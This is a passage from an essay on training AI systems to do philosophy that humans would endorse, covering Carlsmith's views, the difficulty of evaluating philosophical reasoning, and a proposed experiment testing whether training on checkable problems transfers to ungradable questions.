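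Carlsmith also wants something more modest than methods for finding the truth, namely methods good enough to get work at the level of top human experts out of systems that are capable of it. Like Cooper and colleagues, he thinks philosophers agree more about quality than about conclusions, but he still sees the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

Carlsmith returned to the subject in 2026 and was more cautious about philosophy in particular. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he suggests that it may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. Forecasters can't check a prediction about 2040 today, but they can grade predictions about last year and learn from the results. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get this kind of feedback, because they can see where opinion eventually settled but can't check whether it is correct.

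Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, but he worries more about whether they will do it. There may be no objectively correct way to extend an ethical concept to a new case, such as when deciding which of a superintelligent AI's ways of influencing people count as manipulation. If so, training in mathematics could make a model an excellent reasoner without making it extend our concepts as we would want. He therefore recommends training on good examples of philosophical reasoning as well as on related skills such as logic, legal analysis and calibrated forecasting. He especially wants examples of people applying a principle to a real and unfamiliar situation, which academic papers seldom provide.

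It would be hard to verify that the transfer had worked. Going from level 2 to level 3 in physics takes more of the same skill, whereas going from physics to metaphysics may require a different one. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 results on extended reasoning were not encouraging. Their newer index shows better models, but developers changed many things between those models, so it doesn't establish that training on checkable answers caused the improvement.

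A better experiment would start with two copies of a model and train only one on checkable problems. Researchers could then compare the copies on tasks progressively less like mathematics, such as informal arguments about theorems, scientific disputes that later experiments settled, forecasts, and finally philosophical critiques that experts have rated. If the trained copy's advantage shrank steadily along the series, we should expect little benefit on questions nobody can grade. If the advantage held up, that would be encouraging, but the last and most important step would still rest on expert approval.
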